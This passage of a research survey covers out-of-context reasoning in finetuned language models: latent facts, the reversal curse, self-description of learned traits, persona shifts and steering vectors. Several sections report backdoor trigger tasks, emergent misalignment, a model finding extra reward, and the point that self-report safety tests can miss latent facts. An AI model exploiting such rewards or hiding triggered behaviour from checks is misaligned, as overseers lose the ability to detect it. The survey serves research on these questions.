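This task includes the one exception to the rule against practising test questions. For eight of the 19 functions, the training data also included programs that composed them, added them together or added a constant to their outputs. The researchers then tested whether the models could do the same with nine of the other eleven functions, excluding the two that return true or false. The models beat the baseline by 6% on composition and 20% on addition and subtraction. These results are statistically significant but poor for models that could often write down the functions involved. Like the failures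 with two invented facts, they suggest that a model can learn two latent facts and still have difficulty using both in one forward pass.

### Coins and parities

The coin task adds chance. Each finetune covered four coins: two fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The bias was 0.7 in half of the finetunes and 0.8 in the other half. Distinguishing these biases reliably takes many flips. In 122 flips, a 0.7 coin lands heads 85.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and a 0.8 coin lands heads 97.6 times, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Guessing 0.8 for 92 or more heads and 0.7 otherwise is wrong about one time in ten. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that no simple cut-off does better, so 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and 95% takes 200.

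Every model favored 0.8 when asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8. But the models trained on 0.8 favored it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 finetunes and all eight GPT-4 finetunes. On easier questions, GPT-3.5 could often identify which way a coin was biased but couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did both well.

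The universal preference for 0.8 may arise because the models learned biases that were too strong. In their predictions for individual flips, coins with a true bias of 0.8 came out at about 0.97, and those with a true bias of 0.7 at about 0.82. A model that accurately reported its learned bias for a 0.7 coin would therefore choose 0.8. When the researchers scored the answers against the learned biases instead of the true ones, GPT-4's score on the free-form question went up but GPT-3.5's went down, so this explanation remains unproven.

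The structure of the coin data also bears on recombination at question time. The 6,000 examples contain only 120 distinct rows (15 question formats, four coins, two outcomes), repeated in whatever proportion gives the right bias. If the same prompt has the answer "H" 80% of the time, the average loss is

L(p) = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to "H", and this is smallest at p = 0.8. Nothing in the prompt distinguishes one flip from another, so the model can't store them separately and count them later. Training does the averaging, whatever else happens. The open question is how a tendency learned from 15 formats affects the answer to a question about betting, which is in none of them.

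In the parity task, the model sees sums of named variables and has to say whether each sum is odd or even. If A + B + C + D is even and A + B + C + E is odd, then D and E must differ, and enough such comparisons determine every value. Parity is known to be hard for learning algorithms because changing any one variable flips the answer. Even so, when asked directly for a variable's value, the finetuned GPT-3.5 models assigned about 80% probability to the correct answer.

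However, the task contains a shortcut. The researchers drew the variables in each sum with replacement, and a variable that appears twice does not affect the sum's parity. For example, A + A + B + C + C has the same parity as B alone. Of the 32,768 possible sums of five variables, 5,888 (18%) reduce to a single variable in this way. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, about 1,900 of the 32,000 training examples each revealed one variable's value to any model that cancels pairs. The 80% is therefore weaker evidence that the models inferred the values from scattered clues, although they still had to use those values in programs unlike the ones they had trained on.

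The researchers repeated the parity task on Llama 3, using LoRA and twelve times as many examples, and again beat the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter model was better than the 70-billion one at stating values directly but worse at using them in some other programs. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that they tried on both. It fit the training task better only on cities, with a distance error of around 180 kilometres, so on the other three it did better because it generalised better from what it had learned. If finetuning reuses concepts, a model that has more of them should have this advantage. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models differ or how its finetuning service works, and the Llama result is a reason not to assume that size is the cause.

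Wang and colleagues later reproduced the location and function tasks on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, so the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. Evans lists extensions of the method to a model's own traits, such as a tendency to take risks. The exact percentages come from the 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and may not match the rates for current models.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

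Treutlein and colleagues offer one direct argument against recombination at question time. Instead of finetuning GPT-3.5, they put 10, 100 or 200 of the training examples in its prompt, followed by the test question. Averaged over each task's questions, this worked worse than finetuning on all five tasks, and for cities, coins and parities it didn't meaningfully beat the baseline. They conclude that models are unlikely to identify the city by recalling memorised examples during a forward pass, since they can't do it even with the examples in the prompt. More likely, the models learn the latent fact during finetuning.

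Although finetuning used thousands of examples, 200 are enough for these tasks. A city can be located from 200 distances, the harder coin question needs only 122 flips, and 200 sums are more than enough to determine eight variables. Performance also barely changed between 10 and 200 examples, whereas we would expect it to improve if the model were short of data. The ban on written reasoning is fair because the finetuned models also had to answer without it, but it limits the conclusion to inference within a forward pass. A model that could write out its working might well find Paris from 200 distances, and the researchers left that for future work.

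A more serious objection is that reading a prompt and recalling something from the weights are different operations. Attention has to pick the relevant examples out of a long text, while an MLP block can add together many stored contributions in one step. Finetuning on thousands of distance questions might also build a mechanism for combining distances that the original GPT-3.5, the model used in the prompt test, lacks. There is little reason to expect this, since the training task never rewards the model for naming a city, but the prompt test can't rule it out.

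Another conceivable explanation for the failure is that GPT-3.5 worked out from its prompt where City 50337 was but did not connect that location with France. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open models had difficulty using new meanings defined in a prompt even when their activations encoded those meanings. The best closed reasoning models they tested were also unreliable.

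Other experiments found the opposite ranking. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through finetuning. Their datasets described invented celebrities and nonsense creatures, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. It did better with the information in the prompt on almost everything, including reversed statements and syllogisms. For the celebrities, it was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and scored close to zero after finetuning.

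Although these results seem to contradict the city experiment, the two together make a stronger case against the simplest version of recombination, in which a finetuned model recovers its training sentences and then treats them like text in a prompt. Such a model should succeed on exactly the questions it can answer when those sentences are in its prompt. After finetuning, however, Gemini failed on reversals that it could do from a prompt, and GPT-3.5 identified cities that it couldn't identify from a prompt. These results come from two models and very different data, so it would be better to have both from one model. They also don't rule out a version of recombination in which the model uses stored information in some way that has no equivalent in reading a prompt, but that version is hard to test by asking the model questions.

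Differences between the datasets may also explain why the ranking changed. Finetuning did better when the answer was something the model knew from pretraining, such as Paris or x − 1, and worse when the facts were about invented people or nonsense creatures. Concept reuse would produce this pattern. The comparison with prompting also favored finetuning because Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected finetuning to work and did not try to improve the prompts. Performance rose in preliminary tests with GPT-4. The newer GPT-4o also did better than GPT-3.5 on the cities, though still worse than finetuned models.

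### A task with no code name

In four of the five tasks, every latent fact has a label, such as "City 50337" or the coin name KLS, to which a model could attach what it learns. The mixture task has no such labels. Each finetune used two functions from a set of five, for example x − 1 and 3x. For every training example, the researchers picked one of the two at random and showed three inputs with their outputs, under an instruction such as "Map the input to the output." The text didn't name either function or mention that there were two.

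When the first input is −9, the correct answer could be −10 or −27, and the model should give each a probability of one half. One output is usually enough to identify the function, so the model can then predict the other two correctly. The models learned to do both almost perfectly.

If finetuning can reuse a concept only by attaching it to a name, a finetuned model should be no better than an untrained model at reporting anything about the two functions. The finetuned models did slightly better. Given a list of all five functions and told to mark every one that could have been in use, they chose exactly the right two more often than the baseline. They were also better than the untrained model at saying how many functions there were.

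These scores were low in absolute terms, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, even though the models had help. Almost all the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers put a sample of the training format, with the outputs blanked out, before each question because this improved the results. The prompt therefore contained no code name, but it did contain a distinctive format that the model had seen 6,000 times, which could have served the same purpose as a name. The question about the number of functions has a separate weakness. Every finetune used two functions, so there were no models with a different correct answer for comparison. A finetuned model that had become more inclined to answer "two" for some unrelated reason would have passed.

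Concept reuse explains the missing name more easily than it explains the gap between excellent predictions and poor descriptions. A pretrained model presumably has a state for "subtract one" and another for "multiply by three", but it may have none for "one or the other, with equal chances". Finetuning might activate both concepts weakly, enough to split the probability between −10 and −27 but not enough to make the model list both when asked. The model might instead have learned the number pairs in another way. It saw each pair about 45 times, so memorisation was possible here too.

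### Inversion and the reversal curse

Finetuned GPT-3.5 models could also work out a function's input from its output. For example, a model trained on x − 1 could give the input −75 when provided with the output −76, although its training data always gave the input first. This is surprising because language models usually can't reverse what they learn in finetuning.

That failure, which left models unable to name Daphne Barrington as the director of her film, is known as the *reversal curse*. A model finetuned on "A is B" can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inference. For example, "all robins are birds" doesn't imply that all birds are robins. The proper test uses a relation R with an inverse R⁻¹, such as "is the mother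 of" and "is the child of". It trains the model on A R B, then asks for A in B R⁻¹ A.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that functions escape the reversal curse because they are simple rules rather than arbitrary pairings of new names, and because the model already learned how to invert them in pretraining. A model that has linked a code name to "subtract one" can add one to −76 without having stored anything in reverse. A model that had stored only a table from inputs to outputs could not look up an input from its output. Inversion is therefore some of the better behavioural evidence that finetuning teaches the model the rule. The evidence is weaker for some functions. For the identity function and −x, applying the function itself also gives the correct inverse, and for x mod 2 any odd number is a correct input for an output of 1.

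Later work has confirmed the reversal curse for newer models and found exceptions to it. Lampinen and colleagues found that finetuned Gemini failed to recognise the right celebrity and always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question. Ordinary finetuning did produce some correct reversals when the reversed fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts, in this case a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names. The researchers suspect that the model gets there indirectly. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" might conclude that eagles are birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. This is association rather than logic, but it may be relevant to City 50337, where hundreds of examples all point to the same place.

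Changes to training can weaken the curse further. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered the finetuning data for a model with one billion parameters and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. This result suggests that the curse comes at least partly from the data, whereas Evans calls it a fundamental limitation of models that predict text from left to right. Diffusion language models, which fill in text in flexible order, still show reversal failures. *A Theoretical Analysis* explains why training in flexible order helps, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a further remedy.

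*DiffER* also summarises the usual mechanistic account, in which the MLP blocks work like a memory whose keys retrieve values but not the reverse. The store-and-extract account explains the Daphne Barrington failure in the same way. It can also explain the success with functions, because finetuning can store a link from a function's name to a known operation, which pretrained circuits can then invert.

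### What a model's answers can show about mechanism

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether a model that overcomes the reversal curse through a new training method has one fact that it can use in both directions. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored near zero on reversals after ordinary finetuning. Training it on sentences preceded by a copy with some words blanked out, so that it had to recover the missing words, raised its accuracy to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense comparisons. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% and 60.2% with a similar fill-in-the-blank method.

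When the researchers never blanked out A, the item that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero for both models. So the models could answer "B is …" only if training had already made them predict A from B. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't tell the change in activations between a fact and its reverse apart from the change between that fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries. The distances alone are weak evidence, because the team measured activations where the model produces its answer, and the two directions have different answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier could have missed a nonlinear link. The result with the blanks is more convincing, and testing only the finished models would not have revealed it.

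A correct answer therefore doesn't establish how the model stores the fact. A model could answer "Paris" and "France" and pick a French dish whether finetuning had reused its concept of Paris or formed a new one.

A wrong answer can also mislead because the model may still have learned the fact. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, a follow-up looked at one finetuned model that had learned the function 1.75x. Its predictions were good across the training range, but when asked for a definition it wrote 2x, 3.5x, 1.5x and once 15.72x. Its predictions matched the true function far better than they matched its own definitions, so its weights held more information about the function than it could put into words. The coin results were similar. A single model's choice of 0.8 revealed nothing about its training, and the difference showed only when finetunes were compared. A safety test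 that asks a model what it has inferred, and treats a wrong answer as evidence that it has inferred nothing, could therefore miss a latent fact that already shapes the model's predictions.

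## Inferring traits, personas and the reliability of sources

A latent fact can also concern the model itself, a character or a source of information. The earliest experiments of this kind tested whether a model finetuned on a description of a behaviour would then show that behaviour. For *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, Albatross, which answers incorrectly, and Aardvark, which replies to a country's name with its international calling code. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their output, and then gave it a chatbot's name and a question.

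After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in their automatic grading. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. Given enough data, even the smallest model could recite the descriptions in answer to an unfamiliar prompt, but larger models were better at acting on them. When the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by the company that made it, the best model scored 9%.

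The model can do all this without having learned anything about itself, because the prompt names the chatbot and a link from "Pangolin" to answering in German is enough. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing self-knowledge with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

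### Describing a learned habit

Going from behaviour to description is more like the City 50337 task. Betley, Bao and colleagues studied this direction in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In the main example, as Evans summarises it, the training data show a model choosing risky options in financial decisions but never mention "risk". The finetuned model then describes itself as "risk-loving". A single choice is weak evidence of the trait, because someone who takes a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $40 may only be comparing averages, $50 against $40. The trait is a latent fact because it shows only in the pattern of many choices.

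Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to take gambles and another to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which it tries to make the user say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it. The questions about gambling included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request to guess what the finetuning had taught. With LoRA on every layer, the models correctly described the learned behaviour in 100% of answers for gambling, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for the two secret words.

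These scores have no baseline from the untrained models, which matters because the question has two possible answers. The best substitute is a test in which the researchers gave a model the change learned from the wrong task. Models given the changes learned from insecure code correctly described gambling only 10 or 11% of the time, and models given those learned from gambling correctly described the code 18 to 22% of the time. So the self-descriptions depend on what the model was trained to do.

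### A fact about the self or a shared concept

The gambling model may have learned that it takes risks, and may use this fact when someone asks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result in roughly this way and holds that such answers require access to the model's own internals. But finetuning might only have strengthened a concept of risk-taking that the model already had. When active, that concept would make the model more likely to choose gambles in questions about lotteries and to answer "risk" when asked "risk or safety?". This explanation is concept reuse, as in the Paris example, with risk-taking as the reused concept.

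A small calculation shows how the self-description could come for free. Let *c* be the strength of the risk concept, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that

P(chooses the gamble) = σ(w₁c) and P(calls itself risk-seeking) = σ(w₂c)

If w₁ and w₂ are both 2, raising *c* from 0 to 1 increases both probabilities from 50% to 88%. Training rewards only the change in choices, but the self-description changes with it.

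We can test this in the same set-up by asking the finetuned model what a stranger would prefer, with σ(w₃c) as the probability that it answers "risk". If w₃ is also well above zero, the model now predicts that everyone will gamble, and its answers can be explained without a fact about the self. If w₃ is close to zero, finetuning has tied the trait to the model in particular, though perhaps only through an existing concept of a reckless AI assistant. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list all address the model as "you", so their scores can't distinguish these cases.

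Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied this kind of control to ordinary models. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often each one abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict the rates. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself correlated only weakly with its behaviour (0.24). Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its behaviour about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better (0.35). Nobody had finetuned these models to have a particular trait, so the result doesn't establish what the gambling model learned, but it shows that a model can answer a question about itself mostly from general ideas about AI assistants.

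*Looking Inward* (2024), however, reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when their behaviour did. It treats this as a sign of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and found that the training improved only narrow kinds of self-prediction. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can report how it would respond to one prompt because a forward pass computes this, whereas no single forward pass represents a rate across many prompts. A learned preference for risk could be an exception if the same concept is active in every relevant forward pass.

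*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* summarises an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder for the shared-concept explanation to account for. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A random set of weights presumably doesn't match any ready-made persona. But finetuning could have shifted several concepts at once, for example making price matter a lot and size only a little. Ruling this out would require checking whether the models give the same weights when asked how someone else decides.

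Wang and colleagues' finding that one added vector can produce the risk-seeking self-description hasn't ended the disagreement either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes the finding as a hint that this self-knowledge works like a model's ability to notice a concept researchers have inserted into its activations. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for gambling and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they conclude that self-awareness has no common representation. Their result fits the shared-concept explanation, but it doesn't rule out a general ability to report active concepts. That ability might already exist in the pretrained weights, so finetuning wouldn't need to change it and the vectors wouldn't contain it.

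### When behaviour and self-description come apart

If one concept drives both behaviour and self-description, undoing the training should weaken both. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They finetuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either can make a model more harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. Scores run from 0 to 1, averaged over the three sizes:

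| | Harmful output | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, including the originals, self-ratings and harmful output had a rank correlation of 0.79. But retraining on correct trivia lowered the self-ratings much more than the harmful output, mainly because the two smaller models remained harmful. This difference could reflect separate mechanisms, but it could also come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A weak remaining tendency could therefore produce a high harmfulness score and a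 low self-rating, even if one concept drives both.

### Working out which chatbot is speaking

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) used Pangolin to test abduction, a third kind of inference. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, such as from a wet lawn to rain. They finetuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers that described Pangolin, and did the same for two other chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl. In this study, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put some of one chatbot's replies in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and behaviour.

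GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no replies in the prompt and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German, which multiplied the odds by about five. The experiment failed with the other two chatbots, and replies full of words that begin with vowels even made the name Axolotl less likely. It also failed with GPT-4o mini. One success out of three is weak evidence for a general ability. Also, only the descriptions were out of context, since the replies were in the prompt.

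Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model may first infer the description "answers in German" from the replies and then look up the name that goes with it. Alternatively, training may have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal space that German replies activate both. This shared-concept explanation needs no inference about who the model is. They suggest questions that could distinguish the two mechanisms, such as which chatbot would not have written these replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. An association alone should let the model produce the name but not answer these questions.

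In another experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of the words began with vowels, with neither the descriptions nor the examples in the prompt. A model that had first learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a model without them took all seven. *Taken out of context* had reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a model trained on text about Pangolin found a source of extra reward that a control model never found.

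The model's tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked around the second round and had fallen below its starting level by the sixth, while the behaviour became much stronger from the fourth round on. If the model behaved like Axolotl because it had inferred that it was Axolotl, we might expect the name and the behaviour to grow stronger together. The researchers note that later training may have erased the name, but the descriptions may also have simply made an odd behaviour easier to learn. The control model is not ideal for deciding this, because it had no earlier finetuning and the descriptions also taught the other model to give shorter answers.

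### Learning which source to believe

A training set can also imply that one source is more reliable than another. In another experiment, *Taken out of context* used two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the data also included descriptions with no source, each of which agreed with one of the outlets. The model then had to describe the other 20. When the descriptions with no source agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave the TechNews version 92% of the time. When they agreed with each outlet equally often, the model gave the TechNews version 60% of the time. The model may have learned only that descriptions with no source usually match TechNews, which wouldn't require any idea of reliability.

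Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether reliability changes how a model learns from new statements. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" is Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the reliable string agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable string did not.
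2. The model saw only definitions, for new aliases, with the same two strings.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had included the reliable string. Because the strings were random, the difference must have come from the first stage. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had apparently learned both equally well as text but made more use of those with the reliable string. The effect was small and first noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. However, when asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with definitions that included a string it had never seen than with those that included the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

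If the model recombined facts at question time, it would retrieve a definition together with its string and then decide whether to use it. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it answered questions. They couldn't identify from the probes which string had come with an alias's definition, or even whether there had been a definition. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the string in the training text, so the method can work. Linear probes could have missed information encoded nonlinearly, but the first result makes it less likely that the model checks the source when it answers.

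The alternative is that the first stage changed the effect of later gradient steps. Let g_D be the slope of the loss on a definition and g_Q the slope on a question about the same alias. For a small step of size η on the definition,

change in the question's loss ≈ −η (g_D · g_Q)

A training step on the definition helps more with the question when the two slopes point in more similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment before the second stage and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable string. Larger training batches should weaken the pressure towards alignment, and they did weaken the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything. If this explanation is right, the model's "trust" in a source is a difference in how it learns, and the model may be unable to state that the source is reliable.

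The effect also does not depend on an existing concept of reliability. The researchers found a weak version in a small transformer trained from scratch on definitions of numbers, and another in an image classifier. They considered whether the model had learned that the strings mean something like "is" and "is not". But when they used those actual words, in a single stage of training on definitions alone, the model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements only on direct questions about identity, not on questions about attributes such as a person's country.

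### From old bird names to a nineteenth-century persona

Finetuning on narrow, harmless data can sometimes change a model's whole persona. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned a model on outdated bird names, and it then behaved as though it were in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues count six such datasets in that work and list other personas tied to a period among the effects. Some related experiments involve a backdoor, where the changed behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

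A model finetuned on old bird names could say it is the nineteenth century because finetuning strengthened its concept of that period, without the model inferring anything about its own situation. In pretraining text, old bird names presumably occur alongside other signs of their time. Strengthening the concept makes all the old names more likely at once, and also makes a nineteenth-century date a more likely answer to a question about the year. The rule "use old names for birds and be modern otherwise" would fit the training data equally well, but it needs an extra condition that does not improve the fit.

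People find such effects hard to predict. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of their datasets to machine-learning researchers, who correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. The researchers' 63% isn't typical of ordinary training data, because the team had searched for datasets with surprising effects.

If a model first learned the bird names and only later formed an idea of the period, the persona should appear well after the model has mastered the names. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely narrow and general behaviour follow each other, though for unsafe or flattering advice and not for harmless data. They compared the rate of the behaviour on the training topic, p_in, with its rate on another topic, p_out, and found that

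Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Models trained for different lengths of time fell largely on the same line, as did models of different sizes and from different families. The fit was less reliable for a model left out when the line was drawn, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice.

A relationship like this can make the general behaviour seem to emerge late, even though the same rule holds throughout training. If α = −1 and β = 0.8, the behaviour appears in 16% of answers on the other topic when it appears in 50% on the training topic. At 90% on the training topic, the other topic reaches 51%, and at 99% it reaches 81%. On a graph of these percentages, the training task would look nearly finished while the general behaviour was still rising steeply. A late rise is therefore weak evidence that the model formed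 a new concept after mastering the task, unless the results also deviate from the line.

The slope of the line depends on which layers finetuning can change. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how unsafe medical advice carried over to do-it-yourself questions, and found a slope of 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. We would expect this difference if the behaviour spreads through a shared concept, because most of the network runs before the last layers and can't use a change made there. But flattery spread equally well whether they trained early or late layers, so this explanation can't cover every trait.

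## Replacing finetuning with one added vector

If finetuning works by strengthening a concept the model already has, then adding a suitable vector to the activations of the original model should do much the same job. Researchers call such a vector a *steering vector*. They run a prompt through the model, add the vector **v** at a chosen layer, and let the later layers carry on from the altered activation:

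new activation = old activation + **v**

Wang and colleagues tried replacing finetuning with one added vector in Gemma 3 12B on four tasks: choosing between risky and safe options, gambling only when the prompt contains a trigger, inferring a hidden city, and inferring a function. Each finetune on the last two tasks used a single city or function, whereas the original finetunes mixed five cities or 19 functions, and this difference affects what the results can explain.

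### One layer is enough

The researchers began with ordinary rank-64 LoRA finetunes of the MLP blocks. In one version, they trained corrections to all the MLP matrices in every layer. In the other, they corrected only the MLP block's output matrix in a single layer, which meant training less than 1% as many parameters. They scored a model by whether its most probable next token was the right answer.

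On the risk task, training any single layer from about 20 to 30 worked as well as training every layer, and layer 22 worked best. For the function 3x + 2, the best layer was 2, and many other early and middle layers also worked. For Tokyo, the best layer was 15, and only layers 14 to 16 gave appreciable accuracy. LoRA on every layer failed on the places and the functions, and every method did badly on the trigger task.

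The comparison slightly favours the single layer, because the researchers picked the best of many layers but had only one all-layer version. That could produce a small gap, but it is unlikely to explain the gap for functions, where a whole range of layers succeeded.

The order of the best layers is consistent with concept reuse. A code name must get its meaning early enough for later layers to look up facts about it, while a leaning towards risk can enter at a later layer. But these are only three cases, and the Tokyo result comes from a narrow band of layers.

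### The correction moves activations along one line

To see what a single-layer finetune had learned, the researchers computed the difference between the MLP block's output with and without the correction. They did this for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. This gave 40 difference vectors, which form 780 pairs. For the three tasks without a trigger, almost every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

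A rank-64 correction can move activations in 64 independent directions, and these used roughly one:

B(Ax) ≈ s(x) **v**

Here **v** is a fixed vector and s(x) is a number that can vary from token to token. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the researchers also ignored its sign, so shifts of 5**v**, 0.1**v** and −3**v** would look identical in this test. The test shows that the shifts lie on one line, but a constant shift also requires s(x) to be about the same for every token.

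They tested this by extracting the direction and discarding the finetune. To find the direction, they either took the first principal component of 20 difference vectors, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them, or scaled each vector to length one and averaged them. They then set the vector's length to the average shift along that direction and added the vector to the original model. On the function task, the extracted vectors worked about as well as LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more between runs and generalised less well overall. Adding a constant vector therefore recovers much of the effect. The rest may depend on s(x) changing with the input, or the extraction may be imprecise.

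Wang and colleagues don't report how parallel the shifts are after finetuning on data with no latent fact to learn. Any narrow dataset might produce one dominant direction, perhaps just because all its answers share a format. The parallel shifts alone are therefore weak evidence about out-of-context reasoning, and the success of the extracted vectors is stronger evidence.

### Shifting every prompt or only the code name

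The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, freezing the whole model and adjusting only **v** by gradient descent on the finetuning data. These vectors did as well as LoRA or better on tasks other than the trigger task. Wang and colleagues explain this by concept reuse, and suggest that LoRA and vector training both push activations towards the existing representation.

But the experiments cover two different interventions. In the risk task, the researchers added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, immediately before the answer, so the shift is constant across questions. The training data contain only choices between options, yet the steered model also describes itself as risk-seeking, as the shared-concept explanation predicts.

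For places and functions, they added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. Their code located those tokens, whereas a finetuned model would have to locate them using its weights. The result shows what a model could add to "City 50337" to make it mean Tokyo, but not how a finetuned model recognises when to add it.

When there is only one hidden city, a model hardly needs to recognize the code name. The model could treat every prompt as if it were about Tokyo and still do well, and the correction's response to the Trafalgar passage suggests that something like this happens. On the function task, the vectors extracted from LoRA worked fairly well even though the researchers applied them without checking for the code name.

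With several hidden cities, a constant shift no longer works. Let **a** and **b** be the activations for two code names. Adding the same vector to both leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(**a** + **v**) − (**b** + **v**) = **a** − **b**

Later layers would have to tell Paris from Lagos using only what already distinguished two arbitrary numbers. The model needs a separate vector for each city and a way to select the right one. For five cities, the correction might take the form

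s₁(x) **v**₁ + s₂(x) **v**₂ + … + s₅(x) **v**₅

where each s is large only at its own code name. A rank-64 correction has room for this, but the experiments on Gemma didn't include such a case. For the original five-city finetunes, the steering-vector explanation is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

In the trigger task, the model should gamble if the trigger is present and play safe otherwise. A model steered with one fixed vector got nearly 100% on new examples of the kind it had trained on. This is surprising because the researchers added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger appeared.

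Attention could explain this. The model compares each token's *query* vector with a *key* vector from every earlier token and gives more weight to better matches. Adding **v** to the last token changes its query. If the new query matches the trigger's key, much more information will flow from the trigger to the last token whenever the trigger is present.

Suppose the last token attends to 20 tokens, all with a matching score of 0, so each receives 5% of the attention. If the steering vector raises the trigger's score to 4, the trigger receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 19), or about 74%. If the information from the trigger pushes towards risk, the model will gamble. Without the trigger, no token gains attention from the changed query. Wang and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. When they restored the last token's original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

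Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input does not necessarily change its behaviour in the same way each time. This makes steering vectors more flexible than they first appear, but weakens one argument for concept reuse. Neither LoRA nor the steering vector enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, and both did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had one. A vector can therefore fit the training task almost perfectly without evoking anything the model can describe.

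### Reading the safety vector with the logit lens

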